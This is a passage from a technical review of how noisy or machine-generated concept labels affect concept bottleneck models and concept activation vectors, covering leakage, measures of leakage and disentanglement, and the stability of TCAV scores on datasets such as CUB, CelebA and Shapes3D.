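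Even the clean labels in these experiments contain errors, since $\gamma = 0$ only means that the researchers added no flips. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted species labels with the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph. The labels matched on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when the workers were most confident.

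### Wrong concepts compared with wrong answers

Park and colleagues also tested noise in the answers, replacing each bird's species with another chosen at random with probability $\gamma$. This did little harm. Concept noise alone lowered task accuracy almost as much as both kinds of noise together. Park and colleagues attribute this to $f$ being a single linear layer, with too little capacity to memorise wrong answers. In independent training, $g$ doesn't use the answers, so wrong answers can't affect the concept scores.

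However, the same noise rate is much less severe for answers than for concepts. At 40% noise, a crow photograph has a 60% chance of being labeled "crow" and a 0.2% chance of being labeled as any particular one of the 199 other species. At the same rate, a yes-or-no concept has a 60% chance of the right label and a 40% chance of the wrong one. Each bird also has only one answer label that can be wrong, while at $\gamma = 0.4$ it has about 45 wrong concept labels.

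An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) avoids part of this problem because its answers are also yes or no. The task is to decide whether a computer-generated board of handwritten digits is valid. With 30% of the answers flipped, a concept bottleneck model lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy and an ordinary network lost about 20. A bottleneck model that used the known rule for valid boards, instead of learning one, lost no accuracy. A bottleneck model can therefore be fairly robust to wrong answers as long as its concepts are reliable.

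The answer layer can worsen the effect of wrong concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which the researchers moved up to half of a trained model's concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5, without changing the model itself. They compared a linear answer layer with one that chooses the class whose expected concepts best match all the scores together, and both became less accurate. The researchers argue that the linear layer is more vulnerable because one error in a heavily weighted concept can decide the answer.

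Adding capacity to $f$ didn't help in Park and colleagues' experiments. At 20% noise, a two-layer network reached 47.4%, compared with 50.3% for the original linear layer.

### Why some concepts lose far more than others

The mistakes were spread very unevenly across the concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average for all 112 concepts, and about 23% of the concepts are susceptible. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the model's accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others.

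Some concepts will almost certainly count as susceptible by definition, because some must fall by more than the average unless noise lowers every concept's accuracy by the same amount. The finding is therefore the size of the gap, not the existence of a susceptible group. Overall accuracy on clean labels was 96.5%, so the susceptible concepts must have started at about 84% or higher and lost at least 45 points. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random flips and found similar concepts in the group each time, so chance doesn't explain which concepts are susceptible.

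They suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous, and that noise may make rare concepts harder to learn. Ambiguity isn't an obvious cause, because the added flips affected every concept at the same rate. Rarity is more plausible, because random flips make most of a rare concept's "present" labels false. At $\gamma = 0.4$, only 7% of these labels are right for a concept present in 5% of the photographs, compared with 60% for a concept present in half of them.

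But rarity can't easily explain an accuracy of 39.6%. A model that always answers "absent" for the rarer concept is still right 95% of the time. To be right only 40% of the time, it would have to report the concept in most birds that lack it.

The figure makes more sense if we consider one species at a time, such as the Le Conte sparrow, for which Park and colleagues plot the accuracy of individual concepts. CUB's voted labels give every Le Conte sparrow the same concepts. If noise makes the model answer "absent" too often, accuracy will collapse for the concepts the species has and stay near 100% for those it lacks. Susceptible concepts would then mostly be the ones a given bird has, rather than a fixed set of hard-to-learn concepts. Park and colleagues' results don't settle whether this is the explanation, but measuring each concept's accuracy separately for birds with and without it would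 help.

The weights of $f$ also changed. At 20% noise, the five most important concepts for the Le Conte sparrow kept roughly the same order. At 40%, "grey back" and "yellow upper tail" had almost no weight, "orange upper tail" had a negative weight, and unrelated concepts had gained large weights. The Brewer blackbird showed a similar pattern. A birdwatcher using these weights to learn how the model recognises a sparrow would get a different explanation from each model, and the one from the noisiest model would be largely wrong.

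We'd expect this when $f$ trains on so few photographs. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a concept that every Le Conte sparrow has is labelled "present" in about 18 of its 30 photographs, and a concept that none of them has is labelled "present" in about 12. Each count typically varies by two or three, so some concepts that the sparrow lacks will be labelled "present" more often than some that it has.

In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights all belonged to the susceptible group. If weight and susceptibility were unrelated, we'd expect this in none of the species. Park and colleagues conclude that noise does so much damage because it affects the concepts that matter most for the answer. We'd also see this overlap if the high-weight and susceptible groups both consisted mainly of concepts that the species has.

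### Why joint models keep more of their answers

Penaloza and colleagues also trained bottleneck models on flipped labels, and their standard models lost much less task accuracy. The main reason is probably that they trained $g$ and $f$ jointly. Park and colleagues' additional experiments on CUB compare all three training methods:

| Training method | Task accuracy at $\gamma = 0.2$ | at $\gamma = 0.3$ | at $\gamma = 0.4$ | Concept accuracy at $\gamma = 0.4$ |
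|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50.3% | 23.3% | 4.0% | 85.4% |
| Sequential | 59.3% | 47.0% | 6.1% | 85.4% |
| Joint | 69.2% | 59.8% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

Independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor, so the difference in their task accuracy comes entirely from $f$. At 30% noise, the sequential model identified twice as many birds as the independent one. This fits the argument about compressed scores, since a sequential $f$ trains on the same kind of scores it receives at test time. At 40% noise, this advantage almost disappeared.

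The joint model still identified half of the birds at 40% noise, but its concept predictions were not much better than chance. On AwA2, its task accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%, while its concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%. Joint training can produce this gap because it lets the task labels shape the concept scores.

Penaloza and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed labels within groups of related concepts, for example by recording brown wings instead of red ones. Their noise rate is the probability of changing a whole group, so fewer individual labels may be wrong than with independent flips at the same rate. When they changed 40% of the groups in CUB, task accuracy fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and concept AUC (where 0.5 is random ranking) fell from 0.94 to 0.65. On AwA2, concept AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.74, but task accuracy fell by only about two points, so someone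 who checked only task accuracy would hardly notice that the concepts had deteriorated.

Other differences between the two studies probably matter less. Both stopped training when the validation loss hadn't improved for 15 epochs (passes through the training data), so early stopping doesn't explain the gap. Penaloza and colleagues used a different image network, ResNet34, but Park and colleagues' result doesn't seem to depend on InceptionV3. When Park and colleagues used two other networks, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, their models identified fewer than 2% of birds at 40% noise. Penaloza and colleagues did tune the weight of the concept loss, which may help explain why their joint model kept more task accuracy than Park and colleagues' did.

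### Do the variants still use their concepts?

Park and colleagues tested four of the many variants of the basic model on CUB. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives $f$ a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score. An energy-based model (ECBM) learns how well an image, its concepts and its class fit together. An autoregressive model (AR-CBM) predicts concepts one at a time, using earlier predictions to make later ones. A stochastic model (SCBM) learns which concepts tend to vary together.

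| Variant | Concept accuracy at $\gamma = 0$ | at $\gamma = 0.2$ | at $\gamma = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 94.7% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| ECBM | 96.4% | 93.5% | 85.7% |
| AR-CBM | 95.1% | 79.1% | 60.0% |
| SCBM | 94.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% |

These are concept accuracies. Park and colleagues plot task accuracy separately, and it also falls for all four variants. Their discussion gives some lower figures for 40% noise, such as 54.5% for CEM and 56.4% for SCBM. These seem to be accuracy on susceptible concepts alone, not task accuracy, because they appear in a passage about those concepts. If so, a CEM's susceptible concepts are only about five points less accurate than its average, so its mistakes are spread over nearly all the concepts, unlike those of the independently trained model.

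ECBM kept about as much concept accuracy as the independently trained model. But it used a larger image network than the other three variants, so its energy-based design may not be the only reason. For CEM and AR-CBM, concept accuracy was close to $1-\gamma$ at every noise rate. This could be because the models learned to reproduce the flips along with the correct labels, or because the test labels contained flips.

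Penaloza and colleagues report that CEMs kept more task accuracy than standard models under random flips, but the CEMs' concept AUC fell considerably on CUB and AwA2. The accuracy advantage disappeared on CUB when the researchers changed labels within groups. With 40% of groups changed, the CEM identified 66.7% of birds and the standard model 68.2%, and the CEM's concept AUC was also slightly lower.

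When answers survive and concepts don't, the model may be bypassing its concepts. A rough calculation for Park and colleagues' joint model supports this suspicion. Suppose it makes independent mistakes on 42.7% of its yes-or-no concept values, whichever the concept and whether or not it is present. If $H$ is the entropy of one such value in bits, then all 112 values together carry at most

$$112 \times \big(1 - H(0.573)\big) \approx 1.7 \text{ bits}$$

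of information about the species. To name the right one of 200 equally common species half the time, a model needs at least 2.8 bits. The calculation would fail if a few concepts had stayed accurate while the rest became useless. Otherwise, the scores must be leaking information about the species.

Saralajew and colleagues looked for this kind of information in models trained on CUB without added flips. They couldn't reconstruct a CEM's answers from its exposed concept scores alone, because the missing information was in the longer lists of numbers that $f$ also receives. When they covered the part of the bird that a concept describes, the CEM's score for that concept barely changed.

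Models that pass on only a single score for each concept can leak information too. When the scores came from an ordinary image network, a separate classifier could identify 72% of birds from them alone. This fell to 43% when Saralajew and colleagues allowed each score to depend only on a small patch of the photograph. For comparison, the best classifier they trained on the crowdworkers' concept labels for each photograph reached 37.5%. Joint training raised the patch-based model's figure above 43% but lowered its concept accuracy.

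Some of the extra information may be legitimate, because a score can represent shades of colour that a yes-or-no label can't. The experiments also don't measure how much a model relies on the bypass after training on noisy labels. But when the concept labels are wrong and the species labels are right, joint training can reduce its loss by storing information about the species in the concept scores. We should therefore expect noise to make leakage worse, and the joint models' high task accuracy is poor evidence that their explanations are still accurate.

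### A test on crystals

*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) is a rare example that doesn't use images. Delafossites are crystals made of two metals and an element such as oxygen or sulphur. The researchers simulated 33,520 of them and trained a network to recognise three ways their layers can stack. The network represents each crystal as a graph of connected atoms, and its concepts are three angles between neighbouring atoms. Because angles are continuous measurements, the researchers added random amounts to them instead of flipping labels.

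The network used concept whitening, a method that aligns separate directions in one layer with the concepts. Its accuracy fell from about 85% at low noise to about 72% at the highest level, where the added amounts were 10,000 times as large as at the lowest. The accuracy of a comparison network with an ordinary layer in the same place fell to about 68%. Both networks' internal representations also became much less closely related to the true angles.

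Concept whitening doesn't force every answer through the concepts, so the network could still learn the stacking from the rest of the graph. At the highest noise level, the angles it trained on were almost meaningless, yet it classified 72% of the crystals correctly. Guessing among three equally common types would give 33%.

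## What do models learn from machine-generated labels?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers added the errors themselves, usually at random. The errors in labels from a vision-language model (VLM) are more systematic. Debole and colleagues compared models trained on VLM labels with models trained on reference labels, and found that the models' answers often stayed good while their concepts became much worse. In the clearest case, they trained a label-free CBM on CLIP's similarity scores to find the pictures in Shapes3D that contain a red pill. It reached an F1 score of 0.96, although its concept scores poorly matched what the pictures showed.

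### How the comparison worked

Bad labels or a bad list of concepts can harm a bottleneck model that relies on a VLM. Language models usually write the lists, and some of their suggestions for CUB, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice", are useless for recognising birds in photographs. VLG-CBM is supposed to discard any concept for which its detector never draws a box, yet "a trackpad or mouse" stayed on its list of bird concepts.

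To test the labels alone, Debole and colleagues gave every model the datasets' own concepts (42 for Shapes3D, 39 for CelebA and 112 for CUB). In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) also examine VLM scores for expert-defined concepts, because they expect people to trust these more than concepts suggested by a language model.

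Debole and colleagues then trained five kinds of model on each dataset, five times each. One learned from the reference labels, and another from the yes-or-no labels given by LLaVA-Phi3, a small VLM that the researchers could run on their own computers. The other three were LaBo and label-free CBM, which use CLIP's scores, and VLG-CBM, which uses the Grounding DINO detector. None of the five trained its concepts and answers jointly, so the answer labels could not directly change the concept scores.

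The models differed in their image networks as well as their labels. On Shapes3D and CelebA, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM used CLIP's image network unchanged, while the reference-labelled and LLaVA-labelled models used a partly retrained ResNet-18. Comparing the two ResNet models therefore best isolates the effect of the labels. On CUB, every model except LaBo started from a ResNet-18 already trained to identify the 200 species, which makes the answers hard to interpret.

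### How often the labellers were right

Before training any models, Debole and colleagues compared the VLM labels with the reference labels. Precision is the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that are labelled "present". The figures are averages over concepts.

| Labeller | Shapes3D precision | Shapes3D recall | CelebA precision | CelebA recall | CUB precision | CUB recall |
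|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% | 30% | 58% | 65% | 53% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% | 64% | 56% | 54% | 97% | 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% | 13% | 69% | 67% | 92% | 66% |

CLIP returns similarity scores, so the researchers fitted a separate cut-off for each concept, using reference labels from part of the test set. This helped CLIP, but someone who uses CLIP because they have no reference labels couldn't do it.

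The labels for Shapes3D were the worst. Each picture shows exactly five of the 42 concepts: a floor colour, a wall colour, and the object's colour, size and shape. Picking concepts at random would give a precision of about 12%, so LLaVA's 13% is hardly better than guessing. Grounding DINO's figures imply that it marked roughly 18 concepts as present in each picture, about three of them correctly.

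Debole and colleagues suspect that these computer-drawn scenes are too unlike the images the VLMs were trained on, since a VLM can surely recognise red or a cube. The concept names are probably part of the problem too. The objects come in eight sizes, from "miniscule" to "enormous", with "medium size" and "slightly big" in between, and the colours include azure, blue and navy blue. The program that draws the scenes has an exact value for each size and colour, but a VLM receives only the words. A person would also have trouble deciding whether an object was "slightly big" without seeing the others.

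The CelebA figures are harder to judge. Debole and colleagues call them macro averages, which may mean that they average over the "absent" labels as well as the "present" ones. If so, guessing would give a recall of 50%, and Grounding DINO's 54% would be close to guessing. But the Shapes3D figures are too low to make much sense as averages of this kind.

### Did the labellers know the species?

Grounding DINO's 97% precision on CUB is surprisingly high, given that the vocabulary includes phrases that are hard to draw a box around, such as "buff under-tail", "medium size" and "perching-like". Information about which species was in each photograph may have helped the detector.

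In the original *VLG-CBM* method (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), Grounding DINO searches each image only for the concepts on its class's list, as in Li and Huai's pipeline. Debole and colleagues don't say whether they restricted the search in this way. If they did, and took the lists from CUB's voted labels, the detector would never search for a concept marked absent in the reference labels. All its "present" labels would then count as right, even if it drew its boxes in random places.

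The evidence is more direct for LLaVA. Its prompt, printed in the 2025 preprint by Debole and colleagues, names the image's class and then asks whether the concept is present. A language model that has learned that crows are black can answer "yes" to "black wing" without using the photograph. CLIP did not receive the class name, and its precision on CUB was only 53%.

The differences between datasets also fit this explanation. The species determines all 112 concepts in CUB, while a celebrity's gender helps predict a few facial attributes, and the absence of a red pill barely helps predict the colour of the wall. The precision of both Grounding DINO and LLaVA falls in the same order. But the images also become less like ordinary photographs of animals and people, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

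Knowledge of the species therefore probably explains much of the agreement on CUB, though only LLaVA is known to have had it. Labeling the photographs again without class names or class-specific lists would be a simple check. Without that check, the 97% is a poor estimate of how well Grounding DINO detects a bird's features.

### Good answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues measured the trained models' answers by F1 score and their concepts by AUC:

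| Model | Shapes3D F1 | Shapes3D concept AUC | CelebA F1 | CelebA concept AUC | CUB F1 | CUB concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-labelled | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-labelled | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

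On CelebA, where the task is to predict the gender label, all the models with VLM labels did at least as well as the reference-labelled model, although their concepts were much worse. On CUB, label-free CBM's answers were almost as good as the reference-labelled model's, but its concept AUC was 0.25 instead of 0.91. The LLaVA-labelled model's F1 was only 0.03 lower than the reference-labelled model's, although its concept AUC was less than half as high.

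VLM labels sometimes made the models' answers worse. Two models scored just above 0.5 on Shapes3D, which is close to useless. If all combinations of colour and shape are equally common, only one picture in 40 contains a red pill, so a model that always answers "no" would have an F1 score of 0.49, averaged over both answers.

VLG-CBM on CUB was the only model with VLM labels whose concepts came close to those of the reference-labelled model. Its labels also agreed best with the reference labels, so better labels seem to produce better concepts. But if the detector had information about the species, the concept layer may have learned partly to recognise species instead of features, and a comparison with CUB's voted labels wouldn't reveal this.

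### Are the concepts worse than chance?

Ten of the twelve AUC values for the models with VLM labels are below 0.5. Taken literally, these values mean that the models usually rank images without a concept above images with it, so reversing their scores would improve them. It would be odd for three different labellers to cause this on three datasets. Debole and colleagues define their measure as the ordinary area under the ROC curve and mention no rescaling, but they don't explain the low values.

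The values would make more sense on a different scale. Some researchers report $2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$, which puts random ranking at 0 instead of 0.5. Label-free CBM's 0.31 on Shapes3D would then correspond to an ordinary AUC of about 0.66, which is weak but better than chance. The values could also be areas under the precision–recall curve, where random ranking scores about the same as the share of images that have the concept. That share averages 12% on Shapes3D, which is below the lowest value there, 0.17. Nothing in the paper confirms either explanation.

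The odd values also appear in CLIP's own labels, so they don't come from training. Those labels had AUCs of 0.30, 0.38 and 0.25 on the three datasets, almost the same as LaBo's, as expected because LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly. Whatever the scale, the models with VLM labels clearly rank images less well than the reference-labelled ones, except for VLG-CBM on CUB, where the gap is smaller. But these values aren't good evidence that the concepts are worse than random.

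### How information gets through the wrong concepts

A concept is either present or absent, but a concept score can take any value in between, so it can leak other information about the image. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this leakage happens even when the concept predictor is trained without the task labels.

The researchers used pictures of handwritten digits and asked whether each digit was odd or even. The model had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were absent from every picture and their true values couldn't help. Yet a second network that received only the two concept scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

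This works because the scores depend on how closely each picture resembles a 4 or a 5. A digit with some of the strokes of a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one with none, even when the model is confident that neither is a 4. These small differences preserved much of the main variation among the pictures, and that variation alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Models can even predict answers more accurately from predicted concepts than from the true ones. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues created points with two features and assigned each point to one of three concepts. A network given the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy, while one given predicted concept scores reached 95.9%, although the concept predictor chose the right concept only 87% of the time. The scores kept most of the information in the original features, so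 the answer predictor could use that information largely without relying on the concepts the scores were supposed to represent.

The same process can explain label-free CBM's answers on Shapes3D. Each of its 42 scores is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers that CLIP's image network produces. Debole and colleagues found that the "green object" score also responded to green and lime floors and walls. Suppose the "red object" score similarly responds to red in either the object or the wall, while the "red wall" score responds only to red in the wall. An answer predictor can give "red object" a positive weight and "red wall" an equal negative one, so that the wall's effect cancels out and only the object's colour affects the result.

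The model could then find red pills correctly, but its explanations would be misleading. For a picture with a blue pill and a red wall, its explanation would list "red object" as evidence for a red pill and "red wall" as evidence against one, even though the object isn't red and the wall's colour is irrelevant to the task.

Leakage also becomes more useful when the concepts can't determine the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues made a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. When they gave a model only two of the concepts, the true values determined the answer half of the time and left even odds otherwise, which allows 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90% because its two scores also carried information about the missing concept. CelebA is similar, since 39 facial attributes don't fully determine the gender label.

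### Measuring leakage

To detect leakage without deciding by hand which concepts are irrelevant, Debole and colleagues compare predicted concept scores with the reference concepts. They first sort the concepts by how strongly their reference values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then fit two linear classifiers to the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the reference values $c$ and the other using the predicted scores $\hat{c}$. If the predicted scores give a better F1 score, they must contain something about the answer that the true concepts don't. After repeating this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, the researchers compute

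$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_1(\hat{c}_{1:\ell}) - F_1(c_{1:\ell}),\, 0\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \big(1 - F_1(c_{1:\ell})\big)}$$

For example, if the reference values of the first ten concepts give an F1 score of 0.6 and the predicted scores give 0.9, the gain is 0.3 out of a possible 0.4. LEAK is 0 if the predicted scores never do better than the reference values, and 1 if they always give perfect answers.

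A score can also carry information about other concepts, which is what the disentanglement measure detects. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a set of decision trees, to predict each reference concept from all the scores. They record how much the forest relies on score $i$ to predict concept $j$, and convert this into a share $P_{ij}$ of that score's total importance. The disentanglement of score $i$ is

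$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij}$$

This measure is 1 if the score helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. It doesn't test whether that concept is the one the score is named after, so a score named "bald" that responded only to hats would get a 1.

| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D disentanglement | CelebA leakage | CelebA disentanglement | CUB leakage | CUB disentanglement |
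|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-labelled | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-labelled | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Some concepts really do go together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, so a good model's scores should overlap as well. The oracle impurity score allows for this. It compares the importances $R_{ij}$ for the learned scores with the importances $R^{\text{ref}}_{ij}$ that a forest assigns when it predicts the reference concepts from one another:

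$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k} \sum_{i,j} \big(R_{ij} - R^{\text{ref}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

Models with reference labels scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and models with VLM labels scored between 0.10 and 0.20 (lower is better). Among the models with VLM labels, VLG-CBM had both the best score, 0.10 on CUB, and the worst, 0.20 on CelebA.

Debole and colleagues tested LEAK on simulated data with 16 concepts, four of which determined the answer, and it behaved mostly as intended. Random scores gave a LEAK of 0.02, the true concepts with added noise gave about 0.001, and scores that contained the answer gave up to 0.96. Scores that mixed the concepts together gave about 0.6, regardless of how strong the mixing was.

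A model with bad concepts can still have low leakage. VLG-CBM leaked very little on Shapes3D because its scores were almost useless for finding red pills. On CUB, the reference concepts identify nearly every species, so predicted scores have little room to do better, and LEAK stays low even for a model whose scores are unrelated to its named concepts. Label-free CBM identified birds about as well as the reference-labelled model, although its concepts were far worse, and its LEAK was 0.01. Its scores must have carried information about the species that didn't belong to the named concepts, but LEAK counts only information beyond what the correct concepts would provide.

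The highest leakage, 0.99, came from the LLaVA-labelled model on CelebA. If LLaVA's prompt named the class there too, LLaVA had each person's gender label when it answered questions about lipstick or necklaces. Its labels for unrelated attributes could then depend on gender, and the concept layer would learn to reproduce that dependence. The exact figure may be unreliable, because a LEAK of 0.99 requires near-perfect answers from even a few of the scores, while the model's own answer layer, which used all the scores, reached only 0.95.

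Debole and colleagues also compared the measures across all 75 trained models. Models with a higher concept AUC tended to have better disentanglement, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Models that gave better answers tended to have more leakage, with a correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB. These correlations rest on less evidence than 75 models would suggest, because there were only 15 combinations of model and dataset, each trained five times with almost identical results.

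### Concepts that mean nothing

If useful information can pass through wrong concepts, it should also pass through concepts that were never meant to describe anything. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They made each concept by drawing a random boundary through the space of possible pictures and labelling everything on one side "present". They trained a concept predictor on these labels and used its scores to decide whether each digit was even.

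| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pictures themselves reached 99%. The scores always did better than the yes-or-no values, but even those were informative once there were several. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would therefore reduce leakage without removing it.

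Srivastava and colleagues prove a related result for a concept layer with random weights that nobody has trained. Suppose an image network describes each image by $d$ numbers, and the layer turns them into $k$ random weighted sums. They ask how closely an answer predictor that receives only these sums can imitate a linear classifier with weights $w$ that receives all $d$ numbers. The expected squared error is at most

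$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the $d$ numbers in any direction. Once there are as many sums as numbers, the answer predictor can recover the original description of the image, and the names of the concepts don't affect what it can compute.

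Bottleneck models often have enough concepts for this to matter. ResNet-18 describes an image with 512 numbers, while for CUB the original VLG-CBM used 723 concepts and the original LaBo at least 2,000. Debole and colleagues used 112. They think their versions of these models identified fewer birds than the originals because a longer list of concepts lets more information through, whether or not the concepts are good.

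The theorem doesn't explain the result on Shapes3D, because with 42 scores and 768 numbers the bound is only about 5% lower than with no scores at all. A more likely reason is that the pictures vary in only a handful of ways, so 42 scores can capture most of the differences between them.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts the answer predictor can use for each class. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class. If $C$ is the number of classes and $w_{s,j}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $s$, then

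$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{s=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{w_{s,j} \neq 0\}$$

They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to check. They also ran the comparison with random concept layers, so we can see how much of the accuracy on CUB depends on having meaningful concepts:

| Concept layer | Accuracy with CLIP's image network | Accuracy with ResNet-18 |
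|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | not applicable |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

The limit works fairly well with CLIP's image network. The random layer falls far behind VLG-CBM, so much of VLG-CBM's accuracy must come from what it learned about the concepts. With ResNet-18, however, the random layer beats label-free CBM by 15 percentage points and comes within 7 points of VLG-CBM. This ResNet-18 had already learned the 200 species, so its outputs separate the birds well, and the answer predictor can choose the most useful of 512 random mixtures for each species. With such a network, even five scores can leak a lot of information about the species.

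Debole and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.68 for Label-free CBM on CUB. This is weak evidence about the quality of CLIP's labels, because the model uses a network trained on bird species, which could classify birds well through almost any concepts. LaBo, which had no such network, scored 0.27.

A low NEC makes explanations more complete. Many systems show only the five concepts with the largest weights, even though the model uses many more. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the other weights and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed for 49% of birds with label-free CBM and 81% with LaBo, but for only 0.1% with a VLG-CBM trained at an NEC of 5. So the five concepts shown for LaBo usually weren't enough to produce its answer. But even a complete list is misleading if the scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. Debole and colleagues also object to using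 sparse weights to measure leakage, because the number of weights depends on how the answer layer is trained and can change while the concept scores stay the same.

### Would better labellers solve the problem?

The VLMs that Debole and colleagues chose as labellers are typical of those used to build VLM-CBMs, but small or old by current standards. They suggest that larger models such as Llama 3.2 Vision might label more accurately at a higher cost. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to what the best current VLMs can do, especially on Shapes3D, where LLaVA did little better than guessing.

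A stronger VLM should recognise more concepts, but it would still need examples to match a dataset's boundary between "medium size" and "slightly big". It could also make leakage worse if its prompt names the class, because it would have learned more about what each class usually looks like.

More accurate labels wouldn't stop leakage altogether. The model Debole and colleagues trained on reference labels still had a LEAK score of 0.18 on Shapes3D, where the labels were exactly right and its concept predictions were nearly perfect. On CelebA it scored 0.41, almost the same as LaBo's 0.42.

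## How do label errors distort explanations of a network that is already trained?

The effect of wrong labels on a concept activation vector (CAV) depends on the kind of error. Random errors mainly increase the number of examples needed to find the right direction. Systematic errors turn the vector towards something other than the concept, and collecting more examples doesn't correct this.

### How a CAV becomes a score

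A CAV for "striped" is the weight vector $v$ of a linear classifier trained on striped images and comparison images, which are usually random ones from the network's training data. Training adjusts $v$ and a constant $b$ to make $v \cdot a + b$ positive for the striped images and negative for the comparison images, where $a$ is an image's activations in one layer.

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), asks whether a small step along $v$ raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". If $h_k(a)$ is the score for class $k$, the effect of the step on image $x$ is the directional derivative

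$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations. For one zebra photograph, the gradient $\nabla h_k$ is (0.5, −0.2), and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S = 0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 80 out of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of $S$, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as a derivative of 10.

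A different set of random images gives a slightly different CAV, so Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with several random sets and averaging the scores. The analyst also fits CAVs that separate one set of random images from another, then uses a t-test to check whether the scores for "striped" differ from the scores for these meaningless vectors.

### What the significance test misses

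The test guards against an unlucky choice of random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured how much that choice affects CAVs. They kept the concept examples fixed, varied the number of random examples $N$ from 10 to 300, and fitted 50 CAVs at each value. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, as their theory predicts.

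However, the variance of the TCAV scores often stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose directional derivative is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of $S$ for many of these images. They recommend averaging over several runs, because averaging $s$ independent runs divides the score's variance by $s$. *α-TCAV* (2026) likewise finds that more stable vectors don't always give more stable scores.

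Neither result concerns wrong labels. As $N$ grows, the CAV settles on a direction that depends on the concept examples, even if some of them don't show the concept. An analyst who reuses the same 30 "striped" images in every run also reuses any mislabeled ones. If ten of the images show fences instead of stripes, the t-test can find a consistent, significant effect that is partly due to fences.

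Nicolson and colleagues found TCAV scores that passed the test even though the CAVs behind them were poor. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept and 30 random sets. With random comparison images, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate (guessing would give 50%). Yet many of the TCAV scores were consistent across layers and medically plausible. For example, irregular features raised the score for "malignant".

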